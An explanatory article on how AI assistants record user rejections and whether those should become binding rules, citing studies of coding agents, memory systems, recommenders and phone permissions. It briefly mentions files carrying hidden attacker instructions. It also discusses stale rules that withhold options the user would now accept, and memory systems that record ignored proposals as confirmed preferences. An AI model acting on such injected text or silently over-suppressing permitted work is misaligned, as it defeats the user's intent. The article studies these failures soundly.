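# Using a User's Past Rejections as Binding Rules for an AI Assistant

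## What it means to turn a rejection into a rule

A *rejection* is a user's act of declining something an AI assistant suggested or did. An assistant with a memory can keep a *rejection record*, a history of what it suggested, in what situation, and how the user declined it. The assistant's designer has to choose how to use this record. It can change how likely the assistant is to make similar suggestions, serve as a reminder, or provide the basis for a *rejection rule*, an instruction derived from one or more rejections that constrains later outputs.

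Suppose a developer is building a web shop and asks a coding assistant to print order dates in each customer's local format. The assistant asks for permission to run a command that installs a date library, a package of ready-made code that other people maintain. The developer clicks "No", so the assistant writes a dozen lines of its own code, and the dates come out right. The next week, in the same project, she asks for delivery times across several time zones, a job people often use date libraries for. Later she starts another project, a small script for her own use. A year later, somebody has to extend the web shop's date code. On which of these occasions may the assistant offer the library again?

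The click leaves almost all of this open. She may dislike that library, or want no outside code in the shop, or have been in a hurry. A rule needs a *scope*, meaning the situations in which it applies, with its conditions and exceptions, and a bare "No" doesn't include one. Somebody has to add it, and the wider they make it, the more they attribute to her that she didn't say.

### Evidence, note or binding rule

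The weakest way to use a rejection is to treat it as evidence. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model on what users accept and reject. In their simplified illustration, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. So training pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. If the library offer went through such a system, the developer's "No" would be a single −0.25 among the responses of all the other users, used to train a model they all share, so she might well see the library again next week.

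An assistant can also use a person's rejections as evidence when deciding what to show that same person. Jackson and colleagues recount that an early version of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, scored each suggestion on eleven features and showed nothing when the score fell below 15 per cent. One feature was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. A rejection could therefore affect whether that user saw the next suggestion, but the feature did not take earlier rejections into account.

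A rejection can instead become a note, a sentence such as "declined to install a date library in the web shop", which a program adds to the model's context before it answers. The model may follow the note or give more weight to the task. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for memory in the coding assistant Claude Code, classes such text as "context, not enforced configuration". Companies also call such notes "rules". Bugbot, Cursor's automatic code reviewer, turns developers' downvotes and replies into additional instructions for the model to read, which Zhao calls learned rules in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. Models often fail to follow a preference that is in their context, which Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) named the *access–compliance gap* in *TellOnce*.

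A binding rule takes the decision away from the model. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to join language models to rule engines, calls this "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes an action, a rule allows it or sends it back with a reason, and the surrounding program carries out only what the rule allowed. If the proposal is sent back, the model uses the reason to plan again, up to a fixed number of steps. For the web shop, the rule could be a check that reads every install command and stops any that names the date library. *Enforcement* means a mechanism outside the model's discretion that checks an output against a rule and blocks it or sends it back.

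Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains why a written rule may need enforcement. The model will follow a written "never do this" most of the time, but it can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. Enforcement keeps the rejected library out, but it doesn't ensure that the hand-written date code is good.

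### How an assistant remembers

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. It works on the text in its *context window*, the text it can take in at once, and each session starts with a new one. A program around the model produces what users experience as memory by storing text and later selecting some of it to insert into the prompt.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this as a loop. At step *t* the assistant's action is

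aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

where xₜ is the new input, Mₜ the memory, R the function that reads the relevant part of it, gₜ the current goals and π the model. Afterwards the memory changes:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here oₜ is feedback from the environment, rₜ is any reward-like signal, and U is the function that writes to memory and tidies it. The developer's "No" can enter as feedback, but U has to store it and R has to retrieve it next week. If either step fails, for example because R fetches nothing about libraries when the request is about time zones, the rejection never reaches π and the assistant will offer the library again.

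Some systems load a whole file of notes at the start. Others turn each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the current request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, and the model opens the longer notes the index points to when it needs them.

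The meaning of a rejection can change when a system writes it to memory. Du gives the example of a user who corrected a date format on three separate days, which a system may condense into one general preference for day-month-year. That seems reasonable when three corrections agree. But condensing a single click in the same way could turn "declined a date library on Thursday" into "dislikes outside libraries", and if the system then discards the original entry, nobody can see that the rule goes beyond what the user did. This can also happen without the user asking the system to remember anything. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's first memory feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, whereas a newer background process draws on many past conversations without such a request.

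In the developer's case, how far her "No" reaches and how long it lasts would differ with the tool's storage settings. If Claude Code saved a note about the library, the note would apply only to that repository (the project's store of code) on that machine, and would stay until somebody edited or deleted it. It would not carry over to the other project. GitHub divides Copilot's memory into facts about a repository, which stay in that repository, and user preferences, which apply across repositories. Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. Stored as a preference, her "No" would reach the small script and probably lapse well before next year. Neither outcome depends on what she meant. She may at least see the scope, since GitHub (2026) changed the prompt that asks permission to store a memory so that it states the entry's type.

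### From the click to the rule

Turning a rejection into a binding rule has five stages: recording the event, interpreting it, writing the rule, enforcing it, and later renewing or dropping it. A useful record includes *exposure*, meaning whether the user was shown the option and how prominently. It may also include *implicit negative feedback*, behaviour such as skipping, ignoring or undoing, from which a system infers a dislike that the user did not state. A person or program then interprets why the user declined and whether the reason will outlast the task. The system that Zhou and colleagues built stores no one-off instructions and leaves a requirement inactive while its meaning is unclear. For writing the rule, *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) uses a format with fields for the rule's origin, scope, constraint, rationale and date. For the date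 library, the origin and date are easy to fill in, but the rationale stays blank unless the developer explained herself. Rules need to be renewed or dropped because what users want changes over time (*preference drift*). A *stale rule* is one that the assistant still applies after the user has stopped wanting it. The harm to watch for is *over-suppression*, withholding something the user would have accepted. One remedy is *re-asking*, offering the rejected option again to learn whether the rejection still holds.

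Builders check some of these stages more strictly than others. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes one person's set-up in which coding agents could add log entries freely but needed the owner's explicit approval for any change to the rules. Existing rules stayed by default, since the set-up did not retire old lessons automatically, and the owner pruned the rules only once, by hand.

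### Prohibitions, corrections and refusals

In a *prohibition* such as "never install packages in this project", the user states the scope, which a rejection leaves unstated. Claude Code's permission prompt keeps the two separate. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who sees a proposed command can answer "Yes", "No", or often "Yes, and don't ask again", which for a shell command saves a lasting rule. The documented prompt has no option for "No, and never ask again". For a lasting ban, the user writes a separate deny rule, which the program applies whatever the model does. Deny rules also take precedence, so a narrow permission cannot create an exception to a broad ban. That is sensible for a prohibition, but it would be rash to infer one from a click, because a deny rule on all install commands would block every package those commands might fetch, not just the date library.

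A *correction* says what to do instead, for instance "use the built-in date functions". Claude Code lets the user turn a rejection into a correction by typing a comment beside "No", which the program passes to the model as the reason for the denial. A correction is much easier to turn into a rule than a bare rejection, because a check can look for the behaviour the user asked for. If the user rejects installing a date library without comment, that excludes one option but leaves open whether they would have accepted a different library, or the same library's code pasted into the project.

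A rejection may not be enforced as strictly as the user's wording suggests. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control sounds like a prohibition, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that it reduces future references to the information and leaves the original source in place. The request is lasting, but ChatGPT is not guaranteed to follow it.

*Refusal* is the reverse of rejection: the model declines a user's request, such as a request to write malware. The two are easy to confuse once rejections become binding. If the developer types "install the date library" next year and an old rule blocks the command, it will look like a refusal, although her own rejection the year before caused it.

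### Should a "no" bind?

The first argument for binding rules is that they save users from repeating themselves. OpenAI describes the aim of carrying context forward in the words "You tell ChatGPT something once", but a developer who has to decline the same library every week is still repeating herself. If the assistant asks often enough, she will eventually say yes because she is tired. A binding rule removes that pressure. She can also read, change or delete a written rule, whereas nobody could find the −0.25 from her rejection inside a model that she shares with all of Cursor's other users.

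But a passing "no" could become a binding rule. Microsoft's design guidelines for AI systems advise making unwanted services easy to dismiss or ignore, and also learning from the user's actions over time. Both are reasonable, but together they create a problem for binding rules, because the easier it is to dismiss something, the less thought the user may give it. The developer might have answered differently if she had known that her click would still apply to the shop's code in a year.

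An unwanted rule is also harder for the user to notice than an unwanted offer. She can complain if the assistant repeats an offer she doesn't want, but if a rule withholds a library she would now accept, nothing appears on the screen to alert her.

A defender of binding rules can reply that the assistant should show the developer the proposed rule and its scope, and ask before it takes effect. This addresses much of the worry that a rejection shows too little intent, but it adds an interruption, which the rule was supposed to prevent. Another reply is to let different kinds of input establish different things. Handschuh and colleagues describe a memory in which a chat message may set a student's preferred language but cannot establish her degree grade. By analogy, a click might be enough for a note, while a rule would require a typed sentence. But then it is arguable whether the rejection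 has become a rule or the developer has simply written a prohibition with the assistant's help. Anyone who wants the rejection itself to bind still has to say which clicks show enough intent to create a rule.

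## Deciding which user actions count as rejections

When the developer clicked "No" on the date library, she was answering a question the assistant had asked. Most of the other reactions an assistant can log are less direct. If the assistant had installed and used the library without asking, she might have typed "take that out, I don't want this package", pressed a thumbs-down button, deleted the lines herself, or pressed "regenerate" to get another attempt. If it had only mentioned the library halfway through a long answer, she might have scrolled past the mention, or read it and gone on to her next request without commenting. A designer has to decide which of these reactions belong in the rejection record, and which are clear enough to create a rule.

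### Stated rejections

The clearest signal is a stated rejection, because the user names what they are declining. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents and sorted the users' replies by whether and how they pushed back. In a correction, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it missed. In what the paper calls a rejection, the user undoes or turns down the work without offering a fix, for example by writing "put it back the way it was". In a failure report, the user complains that the result doesn't work. A record of rejections should keep failure reports separate, because a user who reports a failure may not be rejecting the approach. If the developer writes that the delivery times still come out wrong, she may be happy with the date library and want the assistant to use it properly.

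Even typed replies need interpreting. Two people independently labelled 90 replies and agreed on 80 of them. The language model that Baumann and colleagues then used to label the whole dataset matched the human labels on only 67 of 100 replies when it had to name the kind of pushback, and on 79 when it only had to tell pushback from everything else. A program that writes rejection records from chat at that level of accuracy would get the kind of reaction wrong about one time in three. The permission prompt avoids this problem because a program can log a click on "No" without interpreting any text.

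In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46 per cent of turns, so an assistant that turned every objection into a rule would add one nearly every other turn. Users also sometimes stop the agent while it is working. One user asked for an update to a README file (a project's introductory notes), but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The user clearly rejected installing things during that task, but we can't tell from this whether they minded installations in general.

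### Buttons, swipes and second attempts

A "not interested" button comes next. Pressing it is deliberate, but it records no words. Much of what researchers know about such buttons comes from recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show on shopping sites, music services and social media. The field traditionally separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and buttons, from implicit feedback, such as skips. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, mainly the video app Douyin and the photo and video app Xiaohongshu, and found that this division missed something. People often swiped past a post *in order to* teach the algorithm. The researchers called this intentional implicit feedback, and kept "unintentional" for behaviour with no such aim. These are the negative behaviours they counted:

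| Behaviour | Type of feedback | Participants who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a post "Not interested" | Explicit | 21 |
| Reporting a post or user | Explicit | 3 |
| Turning off personalisation | Explicit | 3 |
| Blocking a user | Explicit | 2 |
| Ignoring or swiping past a post | Intentional implicit | 20 |
| Leaving the platform or switching to another | Intentional implicit | 12 |
| Refreshing the feed | Intentional implicit | 2 |

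About as many people swiped on purpose as pressed the "Not interested" button. Some swiped because it was quicker, and one participant worried that if many people marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach those who needed it. Another kept the button for things she "deeply detested". Participants also tended to use the two for different purposes. When they described trying to get rid of inappropriate content, 10 of 12 instances involved explicit feedback, but when they wanted more variety, 24 of 29 involved intentional implicit feedback. A person who swipes for variety may like the content but have seen too much of it that day, which would be a poor reason for a lasting rule. Even pressing the button doesn't always show dislike, since one participant pressed it on many similar posts to make room for others.

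The study doesn't measure what share of swipes are meant as feedback. It counts people who remember doing something at least once, and all 13 unintentional behaviours on its list are positive, such as sharing a post with friends (23 participants) or saving it (21). An absent-minded swipe is hard to recall in an interview. Most participants were aged 18 to 25, and they were talking about entertainment, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of their time.

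One advantage of a button in a feed over the thumbs-down in many chat assistants is that it applies to a single post. A thumbs-down under a 600-word answer could be about the choice of date library, the tone, or a mistake in the last line. A designer who wants a button press to count as a rejection of one thing has to put the button beside that thing.

Regenerating an answer is even weaker evidence of rejection. The most similar action in the interviews is refreshing the feed, which two people did to show dissatisfaction. A user who regenerates wants a different answer, but may only be curious, comparing versions, or replacing an answer that broke off. The program can at least compare the discarded answers with the one the user keeps. If the developer regenerates twice and then accepts a version that still uses the date library, the library wasn't the problem. If every discarded version used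 the library and the accepted one doesn't, that is some evidence that the developer objected to it, although the versions will differ in other ways too.

### Why not choosing is weak evidence

Skipping something aimlessly and not responding at all rank lowest. Neither should be read as dislike, because the user may not have noticed the option or may be indifferent to it.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 optional suggestions in a month. The user would like 20 of them, would dislike 10, and doesn't care about the other 70. She notices half of each group and accepts only the ones she likes, so she accepts 10. Of the 90 she doesn't accept, she would dislike only 10. If the assistant recorded all 90 as rejections, 80 of those records would be wrong, including 10 for suggestions she would have liked but didn't notice.

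An obvious fix is to log which suggestions the user noticed and count only those. This improves the record by removing the welcome suggestions she overlooked. Of the 40 that remain, though, she dislikes only 5 and is indifferent to most.

Real conversations seem to have a similar imbalance. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 395 places in a collection of chatbot conversations where the assistant had proposed a way to proceed, and to classify what the user did next. Users rejected the proposal in 14 cases (3.5 per cent) and neither acknowledged nor built on it in 96 (24.3 per cent). If a record counted both as rejections, 87 per cent of its entries would be proposals the user had only ignored. In another 163 cases the user carried on with the proposed activity without explicitly agreeing to it, so the lack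 of an explicit answer more often indicated acceptance than not.

To train a music recommender, engineers need examples of songs a user doesn't want. When they have none, they often pick songs at random from those the user has never reacted to. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, a study of the music service Pandora, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) drew random batches of increasing size from these songs and used the one the model scored highest in each batch as the unwanted example. Accuracy rose until the batches reached about a thousand songs, then fell. Their explanation is that the top-scoring song in a very large batch is quite likely to be one the user would enjoy but hasn't come across, so the model mistakenly learns to avoid it.

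### How recommender systems came to use rejections

Recommender researchers have worked on this problem for much longer than assistant designers, and their methods have moved from guessing at dislikes towards collecting them. In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed an influential way of guessing dislikes from television viewing. Their model gives every programme a user has watched a preference of 1 and every other programme a preference of 0. It then weights each preference by a confidence c = 1 + αr, where r is the amount watched and α is a constant. An unwatched programme gets the minimum confidence of 1, so the model treats it as a dislike but gives it little weight.

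Conversational recommenders made it possible to replace some of those guesses with answers, because the system can offer something and hear "no". Lei, He and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation-Action-Reflection*, built one that either asks about an attribute ("Would you like to listen to classical music?") or recommends ten items. It predicts how much user *u* will like item *v* with the score

ŷ(u, v) = **u**·**v** + Σᵢ **v**·**p**ᵢ

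where **u** and **v** are lists of numbers that the model has learned for the user and the item, and each **p**ᵢ is a similar list for an attribute the user has asked for in this conversation. When the user turns down the ten items, the system pairs each rejected item *v′* with items *v* from the user's history and adjusts its numbers to reduce

L = Σ −ln σ(ŷ(u, v) − ŷ(u, v′)) + λ‖Θ‖²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the last term keeps the learned numbers Θ from growing too large. The loss depends on the gap between the two scores. A pair adds 2.13 to the loss if the rejected item scores 2 points higher than the one the user chose in the past, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 0.13 if the rejected item scores 2 points lower. Reducing the loss therefore lowers the scores of rejected items relative to chosen ones, most strongly where the model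 had scored the rejected item higher.

On music data from LastFM, this step raised the share of conversations that found the right item within 15 turns from 39.3 to 42.9 per cent. On business listings from Yelp, it made almost no difference (97.0 against 97.1 per cent). Lei and colleagues found that many of the Yelp updates did harm. When the model already ranked the right item just outside the top ten, learning from the ten rejected items tended to lower the right item's rank too. This seems natural, since a user who asks for a Mexican restaurant and rejects ten of them may still want another one with the same features.

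The users in this experiment were also simulated. Each had one item in mind and rejected any list without it, so a rejection meant only that the listed items weren't the one the user wanted. But the loss treated those items as worse than everything the user had chosen before. An assistant could make the same mistake with the developer by recording her "No" to one library as a judgement on it when she had a different one in mind.

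Most people scrolling through videos don't answer questions, so the next step was to learn from what they skip. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the video platform Kuaishou does this. Users there seldom press like or dislike, so a skip is often the only feedback on a video. The system counts a view of under three seconds as negative. It predicts the chances of such a view and of two kinds of longer view, then adds up the predictions with a negative weight on the short view. In a seven-day trial, use of the "reduce similar videos" function fell by 0.251 per cent. Skips may not account for all of this small change, because the comparison model lacked the entire component that processes a user's mixed history, which includes longer views.

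In 2023, Wang and colleagues, working on YouTube, brought dislikes directly into training. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev, 2025) summarises their method as maximising the log-likelihood of *not* recommending what the user reacted badly to. If the model gives a disliked video a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 when *p* is 1 per cent and 0.69 when it is 50 per cent. Unlike the loss on rejected restaurants, this penalty can be calculated without comparing the disliked item with a favourite.

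Pandora records thumbs-up, thumbs-down and skips from the same listeners, so skips can be compared with explicit ratings. Its training data held about 13 skips for every thumbs-down. Mei and colleagues trained a model that learned a list of numbers for each type of feedback, then measured the similarity between the lists on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Skips had a similarity of 0.82 with thumbs-down and 0.16 with thumbs-up. The model therefore used a skip much as it used a dislike, but 0.82 does not mean that 82 per cent of skips are dislikes. On Piki, another music dataset in the same study, even thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which ought to be opposites, had a similarity of 0.39. A listener may also skip a song that the station has overplayed, despite having once given it a thumbs-up.

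For negative examples in training, the same team first looked for a thumbs-down from the same day and station, then a skip from the same day and station, and only then a thumbs-down from some later time. They preferred a skip in the same situation to a clearer signal from a different one because listeners may give the same song a thumbs-up on one station and a thumbs-down on another. Without these real negative examples, the model's accuracy at ranking a liked song above a disliked one fell by 6.3 percentage points.

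Ivanova and colleagues went a step further in 2025 and gave negative feedback its own part of the model. One component reads the sequence of things a user liked and a second reads the sequence of things they didn't. The training loss has three parts:

L = L₊ + αL₋ + βL_c

The first two reward correct predictions of the next liked and the next disliked item, and the third pushes the prediction for the next liked item away from items the user disliked. The constants α and β weight the negative parts. On film ratings, the model became better at finding liked films and at keeping disliked ones out. On toy reviews, it separated liked from disliked toys much better than earlier models did, but was 8 to 12 per cent worse at finding toys people liked.

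The researchers in that experiment split ratings into liked and disliked at the median. For toys the median was five stars, so a four-star review counted as a dislike. That can be harmless in training, where the model only needs to know which of two toys a person liked more. But a rule never to show someone a toy again because they gave it four stars would be absurd.

### When users edit an agent's work

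Users of coding agents constantly change what the agent made, which provides a signal that feeds don't have. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user changes to the code in 59.0 per cent of the sessions in an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. In the current release, 59.4 per cent of the code that agents write survives into what the user commits (saves to the project's permanent history), and users delete 29.8 per cent.

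The deletions in that 29.8 per cent are mostly real, since 92 of the 100 that Baumann and colleagues checked by hand did not reappear in the committed code in any form. But they aren't necessarily rejections. People delete code for many reasons, for instance because it was a temporary test or they changed their minds about the feature. Rewrites are even harder to interpret. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way? (2026)* looked at the changes developers made to agents' proposed code before accepting it. Among a project's core developers, 38.5 per cent of the changes were documentation or refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does). Among occasional contributors, 36.2 per cent were bug fixes or refactoring. Someone who adds comments to a function has accepted it. But in the same data, one developer reverted an agent's change because it caused problems or wasn't needed, which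 does look like a rejection.

A reasonable rule of thumb is to give more weight to edits that remove one identifiable choice and leave the rest alone. If the developer deletes the date library, writes the formatting by hand and keeps everything else, the edit suggests she objected to the library. If she throws away the whole file, she could have objected to anything in it.

A program can also miss a rejection when the agent, rather than the user, makes the edit. Agents overwrite about 8 per cent of the code they write, and according to Baumann and colleagues they typically do so after the user has pushed back and told them to redo the work. A log of the user's keystrokes would miss these rejections, so the program has to connect the agent's rewrite with the message before it.

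A designer also can't count on the agent to notice edits. Tan and colleagues inserted small changes that conflicted with the task into agents' working code and attributed them to the user. The nine models they tested solved 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks on average, partly because agents overlooked the changes. The edits were deliberately wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how well agents recognise sensible ones. But the result is a good reason to have an ordinary program compare the files before and after, and to write the record from that comparison.

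An unedited file doesn't prove approval either. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, users kept 65.0 per cent of its output, against 55.9 per cent in sessions where the user and the agent both wrote code. Users in the first group may have received better code or read it less carefully.

### When memory turns silence into a preference

Systems can mistake a user's silence for a "no", but assistants with memory also mistake it for a "yes". Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches for the user, and the user changes the subject. If the assistant's memory holds only "decline sales pitches", it will decline a pitch that arrives weeks later, even though the user never told it to.

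Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios of this kind, each in versions that differed only in how the user had responded to the proposal. They ran them through two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with two language models each. The assistants didn't store every proposal that the user had ignored, but when they did, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100 per cent of the time. Overall, between about a fifth and nearly two-thirds of ignored proposals ended up in memory as established facts, depending on the assistant and the model.

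A separate test measured how often stored proposals appeared as general user preferences in three memory systems. In LangMem, this happened with 84 per cent of the proposals that users had explicitly accepted and 77 per cent of those they had ignored, so the system barely distinguished the two. The figures were 83 and 10 per cent for Mem0, and 57 and 2 per cent for MemOS. How often a system mistakes ignored proposals for preferences therefore depends on its design, and builders can avoid most of these errors.

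No user in the scenarios says no, so the study doesn't show how often a memory system would record a rejected proposal as something the user wants, or a passing "no" as a ban. But the cause it identifies would apply to rejections too. These systems keep the content of a proposal but lose who made it and how the other side replied. A summary that reads "date library in web shop" could become either "uses a date library" or "never use a date library" the next time a model condenses it.

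Storing whether the user accepted each proposal helps a good deal, though agents still make many mistakes. In one test, agents earned a point for a pair of cases only if they went ahead where the user had accepted the proposal and asked first where the user had ignored it. An agent running on the model Qwen got 9 per cent of the pairs right when its memory held only the content of the proposals, and 34 per cent when its memory also included whether the user had accepted them.

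### Which signals may create a rule

A training signal can be wrong quite often and still be useful. If Kuaishou's system misreads one skip, a few numbers change very slightly, and millions of other views make up for it. But a binding rule rests on one event, and if the system misreads that event, the rule is wrong every time it applies. A user's action should therefore have to be a much clearer rejection to create a rule than to count as training evidence.

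The best place for it is just below the signals in which the user identifies the unwanted thing and makes clear that they don't want it. For the date library, that gives the following:

| What the developer does | What it may lead to by itself |
|---|---|
| Types "I don't want this package" | A narrow rule about that package |
| Presses "don't suggest this again" beside the library's name | A narrow rule about that package |
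| Clicks "No" on the install command, or undoes the installation | No repeat during this task, and a question about whether to keep the answer as a rule |
| Deletes the library from otherwise accepted code | A note, and the same question if it happens again |
| Presses thumbs-down on a long answer, or regenerates it | Weak evidence |
| Scrolls past the suggestion or doesn't respond | An entry showing that the assistant made the suggestion |

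Under this scheme, her original click narrowly fails to count as a rejection, but it would have counted if she had typed a few words in Claude Code's comment field.

Perhaps signals weaker than typed statements should be able to add up to a rule. There is a decent case for this, because people rarely spell out what they don't want. Users rejected only 3.5 per cent of the proposals in the chatbot conversations, and 20 of the 34 people interviewed relied on swiping. An assistant that waits for typed statements will create few rules, and its users will keep declining the same things.

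Repeated deletions can show that a user probably dislikes a suggestion. In the earlier example, the user disliked 10 suggestions and was indifferent to 70, so the odds that she disliked any one of them were 1 to 7. Suppose she deletes what she dislikes six times in ten, and what she doesn't mind one time in ten, while tidying up. Each deletion then multiplies the odds of dislike by six, making them 6 to 7 after one deletion and 36 to 7, or roughly 5 to 1, after two. But if she ignores suggestions she dislikes as often as ones she doesn't mind, the odds would still be 1 to 7 after she had ignored the library fifty times.

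The calculation for deletions assumes that each one is a separate decision. Two deletions made in one afternoon's clean-up should count as little more than one. So repeated edits on different days could reasonably create a low-stakes rule, such as leaving out decorative comments.

A stricter standard makes sense where a wrong rule would be harmful or hard to notice. A designer might then require confirmation even for typed rejections, given how often the labelling model in SWE-chat mistook one kind of reply for another. The add-on that Chen and colleagues built for memory systems is similarly cautious. It never treats a recorded rejection as a permanent ban, but makes the agent ask before doing something the user once rejected. The user has to answer an occasional question, but she can still change her mind.

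### What to record

Wherever the line falls, the record has to hold enough for somebody to check the decision later. The add-on just mentioned keeps a ledger with one entry per proposal. The entry states who proposed it, what it was, its status, its scope, any earlier version, and the dialogue that serves as evidence. An assistant's proposal stays "pending" until the user accepts it, and the scope stays empty unless the user states one. A rejection record needs much the same, together with what else the user could see. The developer's click might look like this:

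| Field | Entry for the date library |
|---|---|
| What the assistant offered | Install command for the date library, named in full |
| Alternatives shown | None |
| Exposure | Prompt that held up the work until she answered |
| Situation | Web shop project; task: order dates in each customer's local format |
| What the user did | Clicked "No" |
| User's words | None |
| Strength of signal | Explicit, single event, no reason given |
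| Scope stated by the user | None |
| What happened next | Assistant wrote its own code; she kept it |
| Date | Day and time of the click |
| Evidence | Link to that point in the conversation |

The alternatives matter because a user may decline an option only because a better one was available. If the prompt had offered two libraries and she had picked the other, the record would show a preference between them but no objection to outside code. The situation matters because, as Pandora's engineers recognized, a user may reject a song on one station and like it on another.

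Each entry should quote the user's words exactly, because a summary may go further than she did. It should also describe the strength of the signal in plain words. Someone reviewing the rule in a year won't know what a bare score like 0.8 meant, but they can judge "clicked 'No', no comment" for themselves. The description also lets the designer later change what counts as a rejection without losing the old entries.

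Suggestions the user didn't react to need entries too, marked "no response". Without them, a library that the developer has ignored ten times and one that the assistant has never mentioned look the same in the record. A designer may want to delete these entries after a few weeks, because they take up space and some users won't like an assistant that logs what they ignored, but deleting them loses this distinction.

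## Whether past rejections predict later choices and reflect values

Even a complete and accurate record of the developer's "No" covers only what she did on one afternoon. A rule that keeps the date library out of the web shop next week needs a further justification. This could be a prediction that she would say "No" again if asked, or it could be that her "No" expressed something she cares about, such as not depending on other people's code. Either can be true without the other, since people decline some things every time out of habit, and other things only once, for a reason that matters a great deal to them.

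### How well a first answer predicts later ones

Android phones already turn single clicks into binding rules. Since version 6, Android has asked the user for permission the first time an app requests a sensitive kind of data, such as location, and has then applied the answer to all of that app's later requests for the same data. The phone's designers, rather than the user, decided that one answer would apply this broadly.

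Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, measured how often a rule that reuses a person's first answer to a permission request would match their later answers. In early 2016, they put a modified version of Android on the phones of 131 people and collected data for an average of 32 days each. Once a day, the phone picked a request that an app had just made and asked the owner whether they would have allowed it. Similar requests came up several times, and for the median participant, the first answer matched later ones 84 per cent of the time.

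That figure combines two groups. Just over half of the participants denied either less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of requests. The researchers called them Defaulters, and their first answers matched their later ones 93 per cent of the time. The rest, the Contextuals, took more account of the circumstances, and their answers matched only 64 per cent of the time. Someone who denied 77 per cent of requests at random would match her own first answers about as often (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65 per cent).

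The Contextuals' decisions depended partly on whether the app was visible. A person may be happy to share her location with Google Maps while it is giving her directions, but object when it asks from the background. But storing separate first answers for visible and hidden apps left the match for Contextuals at 64 per cent.

The researchers did much better with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to predict "allow" or "deny". It used the kind of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible, which app was in front, and how often the user had denied requests in similar situations. With none of a new user's own answers, it was right 66.6 per cent of the time. After 12 answers, it reached 96.8 per cent. So past decisions predict later ones if a program has several of them and accounts for the situation. For ten people, the classifier had low confidence in some of its predictions,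 and its median accuracy for those people was about 60 per cent. A builder could use low confidence to find users who should be asked before their rejections become rules.

People also often reverse their own decisions about permissions. Another team had removed "conflicting" decisions from its data, in which a user denied an app a permission and later allowed it. Wijesekera and colleagues objected that such conflicts occur nearly 50 per cent of the time in practice and reflect real preferences rather than mistakes. The figure comes from their earlier study, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), in which 36 people used modified phones for a week. Participants wanted to block about a third of requests, and their decisions depended partly on whether they understood why the app needed the data.

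None of these refusals had consequences, however. In the 2016 experiment, participants knew that denying a request would not affect the app, and they denied 60 per cent of requests. The researchers expected some of the people who denied nearly everything to become more selective if apps stopped working as a result. The developer's "No" did have a consequence, because the assistant had to write the date code itself. She is therefore more likely to have thought about it, but her answer is also more likely to change with the task, since writing code for several time zones by hand is a bigger job than formatting a date.

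### Permission prompts for AI agents

More recent work on AI agents gives similar numbers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share in various situations. A program that combined each person's past decisions with those of similar people agreed with the participants 85.1 per cent of the time. Without any history from the person, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 per cent. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time. But again, participants did not experience the consequences of refusing, and decisions about sharing a credit card number are more uniform than decisions about how to write software.

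Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and surveyed another 115. Whether they gave an agent permission depended on how risky and far-reaching the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. When the developer moves from the web shop to her small script, both the task and the surroundings change, so her answer could reasonably change too. The paper recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach, and it warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue.

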